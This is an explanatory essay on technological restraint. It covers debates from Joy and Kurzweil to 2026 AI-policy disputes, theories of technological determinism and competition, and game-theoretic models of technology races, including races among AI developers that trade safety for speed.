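# Can a society decide not to build a dangerous technology? Theories of collective decision and the record of restraint

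## What it means for a society to decide not to build something

Technological restraint is a choice not to develop, test, deploy or use a technology that the chooser could have pursued and had some reason to pursue. People have long disputed whether whole societies can make such a choice. A much-discussed modern round of the dispute began in April 2000, when Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) are more dangerous than nuclear weapons in two respects. Their products might copy themselves, and small groups could make them from knowledge alone, without rare materials or large plants. Joy rejected defensive shields and escape into space, and concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment,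 which meant giving up the most dangerous lines of technology and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons on its own and without preconditions. By his account, the country reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so inventing them would end up arming terrorists and rogue states.

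The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil answered Joy that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that nanotechnology is the "inevitable result" of a trend towards miniaturisation that runs through many separate projects, so there is no central effort to cancel. In his view, giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for companies and nations, and a broad ban would drive the work underground, to the least responsible people. Yet Kurzweil also endorsed what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to replicate in the natural environment. By his own description, he and Joy differed over the "granularity" of what to give up, which is a much narrower disagreement than people usually remember.

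In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, both then at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, had already objected that Joy's account left out people. They recalled that forecasters in the 1950s expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours of reactors and treaties against proliferation slowed that future "to a crawl". Their historical point doesn't depend on their other reassurance, that robots could not learn in any significant way, which has not held up well.

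People now make the same argument about artificial intelligence. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI was "probably inevitable" from the moment humans invented the transistor, and that if one company or country held back, others would carry on. A reliable agreement among all the rivals would remove the second reason but not the first. By September he had partly reversed himself, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though he added that pacing did not mean halting.

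### Five outcomes that people confuse

Much of the disagreement comes from using "stopped" for very different outcomes. A technology may never be developed. *Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) recounts that the physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, with some 670,000 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima, that was never built. Or a technology may come late, as mechanised sawmills did in England, where nobody pursued them for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

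A developer can also finish a technology and keep it out of use. In September 2026, Elon Musk said that AI research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Governments can allow a technology within limits, as they do with new medicines. And a country can use a technology for decades and then abandon it. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list of cases compiled by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, includes Germany's 2011 decision to shut down its nuclear power plants.

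People often use evidence for one of these outcomes as evidence for another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international ban on building superhuman AI. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on their book's website, they answer the objection that nobody can stop a technology by pointing out that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, that the United States strictly regulates drugs and housing, and that every state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam. These examples show that governments can impede technology, but nearly all of them are cases of use within limits inside one country, so they are weak evidence about whether several rival countries could leave something unbuilt.

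A society can't decide against a technology that nobody has thought of. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, but its absence doesn't count as restraint, because apparently nobody had thought of it.

The motive for restraint also matters. AI Impacts collects cases of what it calls "resisted technological temptations", which it describes as cases where some party could expect substantial value from a technology but passed it up out of concern for harms that would not directly affect that party. This definition is stricter than the definition of restraint above, and Joy's own model case may not meet it, since the United States may have given up biological weapons for its own safety.

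### Who decides

A scientist can refuse to do a piece of work but cannot prevent a colleague from accepting it. Joy wanted engineers to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath, and he cited the physicist Hans Bethe's appeal to all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

Firms decide not to build things more often, and more quietly, than societies do. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) distinguish non-development, where an organisation chooses not to build a proposed AI system, from abandonment, where it stops building or using one. Neither decision binds competitors. Organisations that don't build a technology can also block it. AI Impacts names medical research ethics boards, along with drug companies, as the parties that held back vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. It estimates that holding back these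 trials during the COVID-19 pandemic cost between one and ten trillion dollars and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths.

A state can bind everyone on its territory and hardly anyone outside it. A group of states can bind its members by treaty, but only while they remain members.

No institution above that level can make the decision. Joy wrote that the future would be much less dangerous "If we could agree, as a species", but humanity has no common vote or government. The dispute over AI in September 2026 illustrates this. *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?*, in The Week, reported that the heads of the largest American AI firms backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, President Trump dismissed talk of guard-rails as a "SICK conspiracy" that would benefit only China, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as a Cold War playbook. Each had some power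 over the outcome, but none could settle it. People also disagreed about who should have that power. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agreed that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, given that Amodei's firm was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

"Humanity decided" is shorthand for the combined result of many separate decisions, which may be a result that none of the deciders wanted. Any one capable party can build a technology, so it stays unbuilt only if all of them refrain.

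### Two situations that look alike

Whether separate decision-makers can arrive at joint restraint depends on what each wants. Suppose two rival countries can each build a dangerous technology or hold back. The table shows how one country scores the four possible outcomes, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. The other country scores them the same way from its own side.

| This country | The other country | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
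|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Builds | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Builds | Builds | 2 | 2 |
| Holds back | Builds | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ only in the order of the top two outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by building, whatever the other does (4 against 3 if the other holds back, 2 against 1 if the other builds). Both therefore build and get 2, although joint restraint would have given each 3. In the assurance game, a country prefers restraint if the other restrains (4 against 3) and prefers to build only if the other builds (2 against 1). Joint restraint is then stable, but so is joint building, because neither country gains by switching alone.

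In the assurance game, a country's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other. If we treat the scores as amounts and let *p* be the probability that the other country holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better once *p* exceeds one half. If holding back alone were a disaster, scored at −7 instead of 1, *p* would have to exceed nine tenths. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*p* for holding back and 2 + 2*p* for building, so building stays ahead by one point however much the countries trust each other.

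Good inspections can be enough to secure restraint in an assurance game, since they raise *p*. But in a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the scores, for instance by imposing a penalty of more than one point for building.

Commentators often describe the competition between AI firms as a prisoner's dilemma. The Week quotes the journalist Tim Higgins, who called Anthropic's position a "classic" one because if Anthropic slows down alone, it falls behind OpenAI, its main rival, and if all the American firms slow down, the country probably falls behind China. That describes the bottom row of the table, which is identical in both games. The firms face a prisoner's dilemma only if each would still race ahead when all the others had reliably stopped.

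The answer depends partly on what the parties believe the technology will do. Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins", in remarks carried by Business Today's *Trump calls data centre backlash a 'hoax'*, and a leader who believes this will most prefer to be the only one building. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, argue that leaders who expected the technology to kill them and their children would sincerely keep a treaty. Those leaders would have the assurance ordering, but Yudkowsky and Soares still want monitoring and enforcement because some governments might not share the belief.

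Beliefs about the other side also matter. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who wrote that "Technology may not drive history" but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". The assurance game shows one way this could happen. A government convinced that its rival will build regardless sets *p* near zero and builds, which gives the rival good reason to build too.

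### Externalities, regulation and enforcement

The scores so far cover only the two countries' own gains and losses. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the decider, who therefore has little reason to count it. A laboratory that takes a small risk of starting an epidemic keeps the prestige of the discovery but shares the risk with everyone else. Externalities can make a technology worth building for its maker but harmful on balance for the world, even when the maker has no rival.

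The usual response is regulation, meaning rules by which a public authority changes what people may do or what it costs them to do it. Karpf thinks emerging technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation matters because it changes where the money is. Enforcement means imposing consequences on those who break the rules. It depends on verification, which means finding out who has broken them, but a treaty's members may detect a violation and still do nothing. Joy expected verification to be hardest where forbidden work looks most like permitted work. He thought the commercial and military uses of his three technologies were hard to separate, which would make them harder to police than nuclear weapons had been in 1945.

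### Four theories and a way to judge them

Four general theories give reasons to expect restraint to fail. The inevitability theory, a form of technological determinism, holds that people will sooner or later build whatever they can, regardless of what anyone decides. According to the competition theory, rivals build because each would lose by holding back alone, even if all would be better off holding back together. According to the theory of failed aggregation, a large group cannot reliably turn its members' conflicting preferences into one coherent decision. The theory of institutional failure holds that governments can decide but act too late, typically after a disaster.

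Judging any of these claims takes five steps, and Kurzweil's phrase about economic suicide is a useful example. The first step is to state the claim precisely enough that it could be proved wrong. The phrase doesn't specify who would suffer or how much they would have to give up. One more precise version would be that a country that gives up a profitable technology while its rivals keep it will suffer so badly that it takes the technology up again.

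The second step is to derive a prediction that could fail. Here it might be that every such country reverses its decision within twenty years. A prosperous country that never reversed would then count against the claim. The prediction has to be made before examining the cases. Maas warns of a habit of explaining restraint away afterwards, by assuming that the technology was never viable and that the state would have raced for it otherwise. If that explanation is always allowed, no case of restraint can count against the claim.

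Third, the cases must be chosen fairly. Weapons that were never built are less well known than those that were, so a list drawn from memory will make restraint look rarer than it was. Maas has mentioned a survey of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint and abandonment, many of which still needed investigation. Chappidi and Singh's work shows how much the results can depend on where the cases come from. Of 91 abandoned AI systems in a public database of incidents, ethical concerns contributed to the decision in 81 cases, and organisations had already deployed 77 of the systems before dropping them. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 17 systems that their organisations had dropped or, in the respondents' view, should have dropped. Ethical concerns figured in 3 of those and technical trouble during development in 14. The survey is small, with 28 usable responses, but someone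 who relied on it alone would conclude that ethics hardly matters in stopping AI projects, whereas the database suggests that it is usually a reason.

The fourth step is to compare cases of restraint with technologies that went ahead under similar conditions, and to compare the theories with each other. If a government cancels a weapon because its rival has cancelled one too, that is evidence against the inevitability theory but not against the competition theory, according to which governments hold back when the other side's restraint is secure. The cancellation of a weapon that never worked is not evidence against either theory.

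Last, findings from past cases have to carry over to the new technology, and they do so only as far as the conditions behind those cases recur. Maas found that states and firms had held back on their own more readily when development was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged that these conditions were weaker or absent for AI.

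## Testing the claim that whatever can be built will be built

Technological determinists disagree about how much a ban could achieve. Some claim only that inventions appear in a fixed order. Others claim that no useful invention can stay unmade forever. People often offer evidence for the weaker claim as if it supported the stronger one.

### A fixed order of invention

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued that technology advances along "one and only one grand avenue". In his view, the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill, and nuclear power after electricity. He noted that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that inventions rarely appear far ahead of their period. Nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700, for example. He also thought many scientists would be willing to predict, in general terms,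 what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

His explanation was that an invention needs both knowledge and manufacturing skill. Hero of Alexandria designed a small steam engine in antiquity, but no one could build a useful one until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders accurately. Even then, James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to make the piston fit.

An argument from prerequisites can show that nuclear power could not come before electricity, but not that nuclear power had to come at all. Heilbroner limited his claim to societies that want to develop technology, and he accepted that rewards and public policy influence where they apply it. Interchangeable parts failed to catch on in France and England, where neither the government nor the market encouraged them much, but succeeded in America with government support.

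Heilbroner's theory is therefore compatible with bans, delays and regulation. It rules out only skipping steps in the sequence of technical development. A society that developed nuclear power itself without ever mastering electricity would be evidence against the theory, though one that bought a reactor from abroad would not. A fixed sequence can even help a regulator, since blocking one indispensable step holds up everything that depends on it. Heilbroner also tied determinism to a particular period, when markets had freed technical change and public bodies had hardly begun to control it.

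Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, draw a much stronger conclusion from similar evidence. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and argue that barriers such as bans can only delay its arrival at the bottom. They point out that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They add that the Spanish and the Aztecs, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and the number zero.

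Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable, which weakens the case for a ban that binds only one laboratory or country. But Hall, Héroult, Bell and Gray were all free to carry on, so their cases don't show what happens when everyone able to build something has to stop. Lists of duplicate discoveries also leave out anything that nobody discovered, so they can't show that every possible discovery gets made.

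Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. Heilbroner's own evidence suggests otherwise. He quoted a count by the writer S. C. Gilfillan of 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Gilfillan was arguing that inventions arrive in clusters and so can't be accidents. But if there are 20 ways to meet a need, a society has some choice about which to develop.

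### Autonomous technology

Another group of writers thought that technology had slipped out of human control. One of them, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, wrote about *la technique*, his term for all the methods that people adopt because they are efficient. Allan Dafoe, then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that in Ellul's picture people do make choices, but under pressure from whatever works best. If Ellul is right, societies will readily accept rules that help a technology run smoothly, and will eventually drop bans and rules that make them less efficient. A society that refused a technology for generations, knowing that it was giving up a lot, would be evidence against him.

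The American political theorist Langdon Winner was more worried about drift. He warned that people who keep inventing things may end up on a "sea of unintended consequences", with nobody choosing the direction. If he is right, governments will usually regulate late, because they can't foresee what needs regulating, and will rarely ban anything in advance. A long record of governments foreseeing harms and preventing them would count against this view. But Winner also argued that nuclear power favours authoritarian politics, since it needs central plants and heavy security, whereas wind and solar power allow decentralised politics. This argument has little practical use unless societies can choose between these technologies.

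### The completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. The conjecture does not specify when this will happen. Because it concerns capabilities rather than particular technologies, the fact that Teller's ten-gigaton bomb was never built does not refute it if other weapons can do as much damage.

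The same condition appears in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that if research continues and the urn contains a black ball, people will eventually draw it and will be unable to put it back. He regards it as an open question whether the urn contains one.

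A thought experiment in the same paper shows why a ban on knowledge might fail. Suppose anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, and the American government learned of this early and closed every university physics department. Physics students would try to guess the reason, and some would guess correctly. Somebody would publish the secret in protest or to impress colleagues. Even if nothing leaked, scientists in other countries would make the same discovery.

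A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom notes that only nine states had nuclear weapons seventy-three years after Hiroshima, and he gives treaties and efforts against proliferation part of the credit. The completion conjecture is about whether humanity obtains a capability at all, as it did with nuclear weapons in 1945, but a great deal of policy is about how far the capability spreads afterward.

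The conjecture predicts almost nothing about any particular ban. It is consistent with a ban that lasts ten years or a thousand, and with any amount of regulation. It would be false only if an important and attainable capability stayed undeveloped forever while people kept inventing other things, which nobody will ever be able to observe.

### How competition could make technology look inevitable

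Dafoe's own theory, military–economic adaptationism, published in 2015, offers a mechanism. He told 80,000 Hours that technology opens the door and military–economic competition "forces us through". A group is at first free to use or ignore a new technology. But every way of life needs resources, and groups eventually compete for them through trade and sometimes war. If one group gains an advantage by using the technology, its neighbours must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. After enough rounds of competition, most of the surviving societies are ones that adopted the technology.

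The pressure to adopt a weapon exists even in peacetime, because leaders imagine losing a war and adopt the weapon beforehand. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. Aircraft designers do something similar when they test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for the aeroplane to crash.

The philosopher Christopher Bertram had made a related argument about Marx's theory of history in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*. He claimed that a higher level of technological development increases a culture or state's chance of survival. This claim allows for many exceptions, and the pattern it predicts shows up only across many societies and long periods.

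Dafoe makes the same point about scale with an analogy. Someone who studies ripples on water will explain them by wind and thrown stones, while someone who measures water levels all over the world will find that they rise and fall with the Moon. Both are right, and neither explanation rules out the other. Similarly, a historian who reads the minutes of one committee will find people making decisions, while a historian who compares civilisations over a thousand years will find that they tend to adopt the same useful technologies.

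Dafoe's main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Some gunsmiths went on making matchlocks in small numbers, so Dafoe is probably exaggerating when he says that the Japanese lost the technology. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. After some fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that Japan could hold out for that long only because it was an island.

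Japan's story fits the theory well, but its refusal lasted roughly two centuries. If a government today could put off a dangerous technology for that long, most people would call it a success. Japan's choice did not stop other countries from improving their guns, and those improvements eventually ended the refusal.

Dafoe's theory predicts that a ban in one country will last only while the technology offers little advantage or the country is well protected. A ban that binds every serious rival should remove the competitive pressure to build the technology for as long as it binds them. Regulation should survive if it reduces a country's wealth or military strength only slightly. The strongest evidence against the theory would be a poorly protected country that gave up something its rivals found very useful and still kept pace with them for generations.

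"Useful" here means useful to the group that adopts the technology. Dafoe's thesis placed environmental selection above military and economic selection, since a society can defeat its neighbours and still ruin the land it lives on. So the theory gives no reason to expect a technology to spread if it reliably destroys its owners. But this kind of selection works only if some societies survive to learn from the failure, and none would if the first mistake killed everybody.

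Competitive pressure can also change. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a good deal in the modern era, though he thinks fear of falling behind a rival still motivates governments. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, goes further in a reply to Barnett and colleagues. He concedes that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but objects that complete determinism leaves out the possibility that coordination will improve. He may be too hopeful, but selection works on competitors who decide separately, and anyone who relies on selection to explain what gets built cannot assume that they always will.

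### When no case can count against the theory

Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent cases of restraint. They argue that the United States could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and other substitutes work about as well. They accept that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but reply that it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that restraint will fail when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

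In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, Luke Drago objects that the claim has narrowed. It first covered technologies that emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place, but ended up covering only those that give a decisive advantage. He also thinks it has become unfalsifiable, because its defenders can call any technology decisive if people build it and unimportant if they don't.

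Drago's favourite counterexample is the wheel. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but had no carts. A common explanation is that they lacked suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. A determinist might answer that Mexico City is full of cars today. But wheeled transport came from elsewhere, and if determinists can always allow a few more centuries, no counterexample can refute their theory. The wheel is a problem for the idea that societies converge on the best solution, but it isn't evidence of restraint, because there's no sign that anybody gave up carts for fear of what they would do.

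Renewable energy is a better test of the argument about substitutes. For a long time, fossil fuels had no good substitute. Drago points out that governments and investors paid for renewable power before it could compete, and kept paying until it could. Whether a technology has substitutes therefore depends partly on earlier decisions, and a society that wants to avoid a dangerous technology can try to create a substitute for it.

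The narrower claim is still worth testing, and researchers could do so by rating each technology before checking whether anyone built it. They would rate how large an advantage people at the time expected, how soon they expected it, and whether anything else did the job nearly as well. Expectations matter more than results, because a government that turns down a weapon knows only what its advisers predict. Barnett and colleagues would then have to predict that somebody will build any technology expected to bring a quick and overwhelming advantage. If every capable party firmly refused to build such a technology, and kept refusing well past the date when the advantage was expected, that would count heavily against their claim. Refusals of minor technologies would be much weaker evidence.

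The historical examples Barnett and colleagues give don't settle the claim that whatever can be built will be built. Catholic monarchies failed to censor the printing press effectively, smugglers defeated Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American controls on encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. In each case the technology already existed and governments were trying to limit its use or spread. The failures are evidence about containing a technology, which is a different task from leaving it unbuilt. Barnett and colleagues also picked these examples because they were failures.

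### Paths not taken

Social constructivists, who study how particular groups of people shaped particular technologies, reject the basic premise of determinism. According to Dafoe, they looked closely at the history and found only people with interests and ideas, not "technology" acting as a force of its own. Early designers of bicycles and aeroplanes had competing visions of what these machines should be, and many of those visions failed. Constructivists infer that the successful designs were not inevitable.

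Critics of technological determinism also object to it on political grounds. Taylor Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised its antidemocratic slant, and that some have begun to study how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable. If citizens think a technology will come whatever they do, they have little reason to demand a say in it. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns the effects of believing in determinism, not whether determinism is true. Dafoe answers that people who want to shape history need an accurate idea of where it will be hard to change.

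The case studies show that the bicycle could have taken a different form, not that it might never have existed. This smaller claim still has practical value if some forms of a technology are much safer than others. Dafoe suspects that claims about lost alternatives are often exaggerated. He doubts, for instance, that more early investment would have made electric cars or solar power succeed. In AI, he says, researchers understood the basic method for training neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make it useful, and once it was cheap enough, somebody was bound to try the method.

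Matthijs Maas gives the broadest reply in an ongoing series of essays on how differently the history of technology could have gone. In *No True Scotland* (Maas, 2026), he argues against dismissing awkward cases because they come from societies that were not "real" technological civilisations. The city of Cahokia, for example, dominated a complex and hierarchical society that had no writing system. This contradicts the claim that writing must appear at a certain stage, but a defender of the claim could dismiss Cahokia on those grounds.

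Maas examines several standards by which a society might count as a civilisation and finds problems with all of them. If a civilisation is defined as a society with cities, writing and an army, then the claim that all civilisations developed these things is circular. If the standard is great monuments, much depends on the building material. The Kushan empire built wooden towers between 400 and 700 feet tall, but lightning burned them down. A moral standard would exclude the technologies of oppressive states, which nobody wants to do. Resilience also fails as a standard, because states sometimes fell to rivals with simpler technology.

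Maas takes most seriously the idea that only societies on the path to the industrial revolution count as evidence. Heilbroner held a version of this idea in later work, arguing that technical change before capitalism was more contingent because no strong economic force guided it. Maas replies that historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. If the cause was accessible coal, most earlier choices about technology were irrelevant to it, but if it was the exchange of ideas through printing, a different set of choices mattered. Until historians settle that dispute, nobody can say which societies were on the path and which had left it. Maas therefore wants to admit a wide range of societies as evidence and then judge how much can be learned from each.

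His rule is fair, but the evidence it admits counts more against some theories than others. Cahokia is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that all societies must pass through the same stages. It is a much smaller problem for Dafoe, who would expect societies to differ when they are isolated from strong competitors. States that fell to rivals with simpler technology are harder for him to explain, because their technology should have helped them win. But such cases would have to be common to refute him.

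### Why order and timing still matter

Bostrom thinks restraint would have a point even if every dangerous technology were certain to arrive eventually, although he has little hope for relinquishment in general. He defines technology so broadly that giving it up would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, which he considers unrealistic. The completion conjecture makes an exception for a world in which development ceases, but he thinks the resulting stagnation would itself be a catastrophe.

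Bostrom accepts targeted restraint. He would discourage research into using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy could not make up for an easier path to the bomb. He also advises caution about speeding up machines that make DNA, and suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service. This is close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment.

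Such restraint is half of what Bostrom calls differential technological development. The other half is speeding up protective technologies, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. The principle is compatible with determinism because it concerns when technologies arrive. Suppose that a weapon appears five years before the defence against it, and that each unprotected year carries a 4% chance of disaster. The chance over the whole gap is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. If people shorten the gap to two years by delaying the weapon or speeding up the defence, the chance falls to about 8%, even though both technologies still arrive.

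Delaying a dangerous technology can matter even without a specific defence against it. If societies are gradually getting better at handling dangerous inventions, they will be better prepared for one that arrives later. Bostrom adds that even if disaster were unavoidable, many people would prefer it to come after they and their families were dead.

Dafoe supports the idea but doubts that it is easy to carry out. His model case is the seatbelt, which somebody could have invented before the car. Usually, though, someone has to identify two technically possible paths and predict where each will lead, and people are bad at both tasks. The market might also soon have supplied the safer technology anyway. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers. Researchers worried about safety developed it, but companies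 needed something like it to make their products useful, so he suggests that the early work may have brought it forward by only about two years. Wiblin raises the possibility that this work made matters worse by speeding up AI as a whole.

A two-year delay would help if the danger fell within those two years. But Bostrom does not expect good timing to be enough where a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where attackers would keep the advantage even with the most advanced technology possible. In the example above, if the defence never came and the yearly risk stayed at 4%, disaster would eventually be almost certain, and delaying the weapon would only postpone the disaster.

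## Working out whether competition forces everyone to build

Competition pushes a country to build a dangerous technology only if building leaves it better off than holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by building whatever its rivals do. In an assurance game, it gains only if they build too. In a game of chicken, it gains only if they hold back, so one side tends to build while the other stays out. If a country never gains by building, it has no reason to race.

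### A prize that destroys the winner

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace used three small games to argue that AI may not be an arms race. In her arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a country with more weapons than its rival takes everything the rival owns, worth ten units. In her "suicide race", everyone loses ten units if anybody builds. Her third game combines the two. If anybody builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything, and otherwise the arms race rules apply. The table shows one country's average result.

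| This country | The other country | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Holds back | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Builds | Builds | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Holds back | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Whatever the rival does, building is better by nine units in the arms race, and holding back is better in the suicide race. With a 50% chance of destruction, the best move is to copy the rival, by holding back if the rival holds back (0 rather than −1) and building if the rival builds (−6 rather than −10). This is an assurance game, and it differs from the arms race only in how dangerous the technology is.

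With the same numbers, the best move depends on the chance of destruction, *d*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*d*, which drops below zero once *d* passes 45%. If the rival is building anyway, joining in is worth −1 − 10*d* and staying out is worth −10, so joining in is better until *d* reaches 90%. A country therefore builds whatever its rival does when *d* is below 45%, copies its rival between 45% and 90%, and never builds above 90%.

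Grace made up these values, and she points out that human extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times a research budget. If destruction meant a loss of 100 units, the lower threshold would fall to about 8%, but the upper one would stay at 90% because a second builder adds no danger in her game. A country that is sure its rival will build therefore gains no safety by abstaining. If every extra project brought its own risk, the upper threshold would fall too.

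Rival governments may also judge the danger differently. With Grace's original numbers, a government that puts the chance of destruction at 20% will build regardless, and a rival that puts it at 60% will build in response.

Grace's friends also objected that even a small chance of a good outcome might justify racing if the other side would do something much worse with its victory. She answered with a more detailed model in which two developers divide their effort between safety and speed. In one version, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts no effort into safety, and half of the cautious developer's safety work also protects the rival's AI. The cautious developer still does best by putting all its effort into safety and giving up any chance of winning. Grace doubts that the model is very good, and its result depends on the rival using the other side's safety work.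 But it shows that racing can be a mistake even in a situation that sounds like a race.

### Racing at the expense of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how carefully *n* teams will work if none of them drops out of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

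A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

The calculation is easiest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the expected gain, *se*ε/µ, equals the expected loss, ε/*n*. Safety then settles at *s* = µ/(*en*), unless µ is at least *en*, in which case teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance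 of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
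| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every row, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, so the winner cuts corners only when all the teams are weak. When all the capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind.

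Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field is more likely to include a team strong enough to win while taking care. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%. Armstrong and colleagues think merging teams and reducing enmity would help in most situations.

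Their model can't show that competition forces everyone to build, because no team in it has the option of staying out. It also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by working more slowly. If nobody knows how to make the technology safe, these figures understate the danger of a race.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the best performer always wins. In its model of two states, a state that leads by *k* in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, and a 98% chance if *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small shortcut greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

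This change overturns part of the earlier result about information. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. But unless the race is highly decisive, it is now safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. States take more care when they discover a wide gap and cut back on safety when they discover they are level, and the first effect outweighs the second when luck plays a large part. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the two effects are equal at about *m* = 6.

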